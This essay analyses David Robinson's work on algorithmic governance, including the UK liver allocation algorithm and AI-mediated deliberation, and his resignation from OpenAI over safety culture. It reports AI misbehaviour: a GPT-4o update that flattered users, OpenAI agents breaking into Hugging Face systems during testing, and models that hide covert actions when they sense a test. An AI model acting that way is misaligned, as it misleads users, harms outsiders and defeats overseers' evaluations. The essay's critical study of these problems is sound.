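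Suppose two patients would each survive for 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant. Without one, the younger patient would survive for 3.5 years and the older patient for 2. The algorithm counts a gain of one year for the younger patient and 2.5 for the older, even if the younger one would live for decades with the transplant. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that no patient under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

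A patient group had explained this problem through official channels in 2015. The simulations before launch also contained clear signs that predicted survival after a transplant barely affected the ranking, although modelling it was supposed to be the main reason for the new system. Officials published the algorithm's 28 variables, but the list did not reveal what the five-year limit would do. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned by accident that the algorithm existed, and the health service repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She worked out how it treated younger patients from an online calculator that a surgeon and his team had built.

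Later analysis found that the algorithm had rarely given livers to cancer patients in its first three years, and a 2022 revision addressed this but left the age problem in place. Narayanan and colleagues also report that the algorithm saves more lives than the system it replaced.

Britain therefore had some version of all four tools. The patient group's objection was at least as precise as Grawe's, but it did not change the design. In the US, the registry had charted the effect on each age group and shown the chart at a public meeting, where it was hard to ignore. That may explain the different result, though Narayanan and colleagues say it is unclear why the British warning had no effect.

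### Ten years of debate

Narayanan and colleagues call *Voices in the Code* excellent, but they object that a far worse system stayed in place during the decade of debate. KAS was forecast to gain about 2,100 years of life annually, measured against staying on the waiting list, so each year of delay meant a substantial loss. Most software also changes much faster than the kidney system did. Robinson mainly suggests spreading the cost of good governance over many decisions, which a national system can do more easily than a small one. This makes deliberation more affordable but not necessarily faster.

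In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call slowness the only serious limitation of the kidney process. They say it took 20 years, about twice Robinson's figure. They use the case to introduce a possible solution, the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to help people with different views find common ground. Google DeepMind built the system, which was tested in a 2024 experiment.

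Participants in small groups wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked these, criticised the winner and then ranked revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

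Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those written by human mediators, and the system took seconds to write a statement where the mediators took minutes. Groups became less divided, and the researchers replicated their findings in a demographically representative UK sample. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism the system gave minority views too much weight.

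The experiment tested discussion of public questions, and nobody used the results to design an algorithm. But it suggests that one part of the kidney process, finding wording that people with different views can accept, could be much faster. Tessler and colleagues leave the gathering of opinions outside their scope, so the method doesn't solve the problem of who takes part. It also requires a new moral choice, because someone has to decide how to weigh participants' preferences. An earlier version of the system could weigh them equally or consider only the participant who disagreed most. Fifteen minutes may also be too short for the gradual changes of mind that Robinson observed.

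### Hiring, policing and companies

Robinson said transplantation's methods might be hard to copy because the transplant system has to inspire public confidence. Organs are not for sale, and the system depends on people choosing to donate them. An employer that screens job applicants with software has no comparable need to win the trust of the people it rejects.

The transplant world is also small. Doctors, officials and patients met in person for years, and Robinson thinks this made it harder for them to dismiss one another. They worked on a single national system with shared data. A favourable review of Robinson's book on the blog DemocracySpot took this as evidence for centralisation and suggested that local decisions about organs would probably have worked less well. The process would be harder to repeat in hiring, where employers use many different tools and don't share their data. In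 policing and pretrial detention, people also disagree about the purpose of the system, whereas everyone in the kidney debate wanted more patients to live longer.

Robinson's best reply for private companies is regulation. When an audience member at Data & Society asked about health insurers, he pointed to car insurance, where legislatures have barred insurers from penalising customers who defaulted on a loan because of a relative's terminal illness. Lawmakers can therefore impose a moral judgement on a commercial formula without a decade of meetings. He also noted that people can participate without being invited, as disabled people did when they organised themselves and helped to shape the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

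Robinson was optimistic that this could extend to machine learning. However complicated an algorithm becomes, he said, "there's always a whiteboard somewhere", meaning that some group of people still decides whether its behaviour is acceptable. Even so, he doubts that people will ever fully accept algorithms making hard moral decisions, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of a podcast interview. The practical difficulty is including outsiders in the group that decides. The transplant network reserves board seats for patients, donors and their families. People affected by a private company's software usually have no such right, so they depend on regulators, lawsuits or the company's willingness to include them.

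## What did Robinson do at OpenAI, and why did he resign?

Robinson began at OpenAI in policy planning. He later moved to the Safety Systems team and became its head of safety transparency (Leeman, *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'*, 2026). By his own account, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding which severe risks to test for and what safeguards a model needs. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models. When he left after three and a half years, he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (TechCrunch, quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

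The journalist Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, describes the job as a conduit between the teams building the models and the interested public. Robinson's group had to be close enough to the engineers to understand a model, then explain it to outsiders. He was therefore well placed to know what OpenAI measured and what it published. He has less authority on how the models work internally, which he says nobody fully understands.

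### The framework and the system cards

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as "High" if it could amplify an existing route to such harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It counts as "Critical" if it could open up a new route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, since the model might do damage before release.

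Staff test each model and write a report on its capabilities. If the model reaches the High level, they write another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The 2025 edition allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

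A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes when it releases a model. It usually includes the results of dangerous-capability tests, how often the model produced forbidden content, outside testers' findings and the safeguards the company added. Readers can learn that OpenAI rated a model High for biology and roughly why, but they usually can't rerun the tests. OpenAI also decides which releases need a card. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not a frontier model.

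### The case against trial and error

Robinson published his reasons for resigning in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He knew that such announcements had become something of a cliché. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, had left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left that October. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, there were reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

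In the essay, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes, Robinson calls his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He objects instead to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. He writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures".

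An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows both the appeal of the method and the problem with it. The public found a fault that OpenAI had missed, but only because OpenAI had already exposed them to it. OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Within days of the launch, users were complaining that ChatGPT flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to test for flattery before later releases.

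"Guarantees" is a strong word, but the arithmetic mostly supports it. Suppose each launch has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, in 12 launches, and about 87 per cent in 40. A defender of iterative deployment could fairly reply that the 5 per cent should shrink as the company learns from each failure. Robinson therefore needs his next premise, that failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. If failures become half as common but each does three times as much damage, the expected damage still rises by half. And if one failure could be catastrophic, the company may not get a chance to apply what it learned.

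His main evidence is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Robinson cites the breach as a failure to stop AI from going rogue in testing. It supports his claim about scale, since breaking into another company is a larger failure than a chatbot flattering its users. It fits less well with a complaint about deployment, because it happened in a test and not through a product release. But that arguably makes his worry more serious, since a company can harm outsiders with a model it hasn't released.

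Robinson argues that the available tests are too weak to remedy this. Measures of whether a model shares human values are coarse, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well.

OpenAI had already run into this problem. In September 2025 it and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. It also made the models more likely to remark that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness by itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, and the test scores alone don't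 show how much.

### Nuclear plants and airports

Robinson thinks other industries have already solved part of the problem. Nuclear plants and airports use layers of backup and slow, careful planning to keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he writes, in a passage that Constantin quotes. He argues that OpenAI has too few people with that kind of experience and moves from launch to launch too quickly to change. He concludes that stronger incentives have to come from outside.

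If a plant has three barriers that fail independently, each once in a hundred emergencies, all three will fail together about once in a million emergencies. But if a single event disables all three once in a thousand emergencies, the chance of disaster is about one in a thousand, and a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. Barriers failed together at Fukushima in 2011, where an earthquake cut off outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. An AI company that uses one model to monitor another has the same problem, because models trained in similar ways may miss the same things.

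An obvious objection to the comparison is that nuclear power and aviation themselves became safer partly through trial and error, as people studied what had gone wrong. In 1977 a captain at Tenerife began his take-off without clearance and dismissed his flight engineer's question. The resulting collision killed 583 people, and airlines later trained crews to challenge their captains. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

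This weakens but doesn't remove the contrast between OpenAI's method and theirs. A nuclear operator has to persuade a regulator that a plant is safe before running it, and has to analyse accidents that have never happened. When an airliner crashes, investigators who don't work for the airline publish what they find, and regulators can make every operator fix the fault. AI companies could copy these arrangements without first repeating the accidents that led to them. Learning from accidents also depends on society surviving even the worst of them, as it did with air crashes but may not with the failures Robinson fears.

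Another objection comes from Robinson's own description of the technology. When Ezra Klein of the New York Times asked him on 7 October what AI is, he answered "an alien mind", and Leeman quotes his explanation: "We did not engineer it. We engineered the systems around it". Robinson added that nobody knows why pre-training works, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data before the company adjusts it to be more useful. Reactor designers know the physics of their fuel and can estimate how often a pump will break, but nobody can list all the ways a large model might fail. Unlike a pump, a model may also behave better when it is being inspected.

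Robinson's distinction between the mind and the systems around it suggests which nuclear safety methods could carry over to AI. Even without understanding a model, a company can require two people to approve a dangerous experiment, limit what the model can reach on a network, keep a shutdown mechanism that the model can't touch, and report near misses to its competitors. The Hugging Face breach was at least partly a failure of these surrounding systems, so nuclear-style discipline might well have helped. But that discipline can't provide a trustworthy estimate of how a new model will behave, and a company that adopted the paperwork of nuclear safety without such an estimate could become overconfident.

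Two days after Robinson's interview, Klein spoke to Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned the slow pace of the kidney reforms and directs the Princeton centre that Robinson helped to set up. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan argues that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies to give people a road map. The programme did not present this as a reply to Robinson, and in one respect it supports his case, because rules from aviation are more likely to work if AI resembles earlier technologies. If AI is an alien mind, those rules are less likely to suit it, even though there is more reason for caution.

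### How far Robinson's mind changed

When Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023, he was sceptical of both those who expected AI to transform everything for the better and those who expected it to end in catastrophe. After three years there, he could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong. Marshall, who shares much of Robinson's original scepticism, thought his change of mind was worth listening to because he does not come from the Silicon Valley circles that had long made those arguments.

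Robinson's change of view was modest. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had recently resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all" within a decade. Robinson told Klein, "I think we are going to survive", but said that the technology could do very serious harm. His case for stricter safeguards requires only a real possibility of disaster, so he doesn't need to give a date or a probability.

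Matias (2026), who had discussed Robinson's book with him at the Knight Institute, called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew. He wrote that people should take notice when Robinson decides that a problem is too endemic to solve from the inside. Matias's praise is good evidence that Robinson means what he says, but readers can learn little about conditions at OpenAI from a friend's opinion of his judgement. Marshall, by contrast, suspects that anyone who works at a company like OpenAI for three years will absorb some of its assumptions, and he thought he heard them when Robinson and Klein talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior".

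Marshall's larger doubt is about alignment, the industry's term for making AI behave as people expect or in line with human values. He finds the idea "wildly under-articulated" and possibly incoherent, because human values and intelligence are both much harder to define than discussions of alignment allow. If he is right, Robinson's complaint that the measures are coarse doesn't go far enough, since better measures couldn't fix an idea that nobody has defined. A company can still check for narrower things, such as whether an agent broke into a computer it had no permission to use.

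Marshall nevertheless accepts Robinson's practical conclusion. He thinks regulators should respond in much the same way whether the dangerous behaviour is inherent in advanced AI or the teams building it are sloppy. That seems right for containment and incident reporting. It is less clearly right for a decision to stop training altogether, since better management would fix sloppiness but might do nothing about a danger inherent in the technology.

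### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) noted that OpenAI was pausing training when Robinson left.

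OpenAI could point out that it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week Robinson's essay came out, after the model failed the company's safety tests, as Constantin reported. The cancellation is evidence against the idea that OpenAI releases whatever it builds. It shows that the tests can stop a launch when they find a problem, but not how often they miss one because the model recognises that it is being tested. Cancelling a launch also comes too late to prevent harm during testing. Pausing training would address that problem better, provided the company knows when to pause.

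OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). That pressure was considerable. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and both seemed to be struggling to balance safety research against the need to win over software developers, as Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August, the month after the Hugging Face breach, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. The date makes Robinson's picture of a sprint easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that the company was careless, since it may have fixed the faults first.

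Two days after the essay, Altman argued more directly for tolerating failures. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. People accept this reasoning about cars and medicines, and Robinson's argument doesn't require a world without accidents. He and Altman seem to differ over whether the harms will stay small enough for the benefits to outweigh them. Past releases are a poor guide to that if each new model can do things earlier ones could not.

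Robinson doubts that hiring people with experience of nuclear plants or airports would be enough while OpenAI keeps moving at its present speed. A firm that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the clause about less careful rivals in OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how that pressure can affect safety rules. A law that applied to every company would remove much of the advantage of neglecting safety, at least within the country that passed it. Robinson therefore wants the government to regulate advanced AI with caution similar to what it applies to nuclear power and aviation.

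Some industry leaders were coming to agree with him in part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman backed the plan but said the two companies still differed on regulation. Robinson kept up his criticism, telling NPR on 10 October that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, according to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

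Outside incentives could resemble those in the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each working plant and can order a plant to shut down. The institute that operators founded after Three Mile Island also grades plants, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. OpenAI has promised to work with more outside testers, who could give it better information about its models. But under the framework Robinson helped write, the company's own leaders decide what to do with that information.
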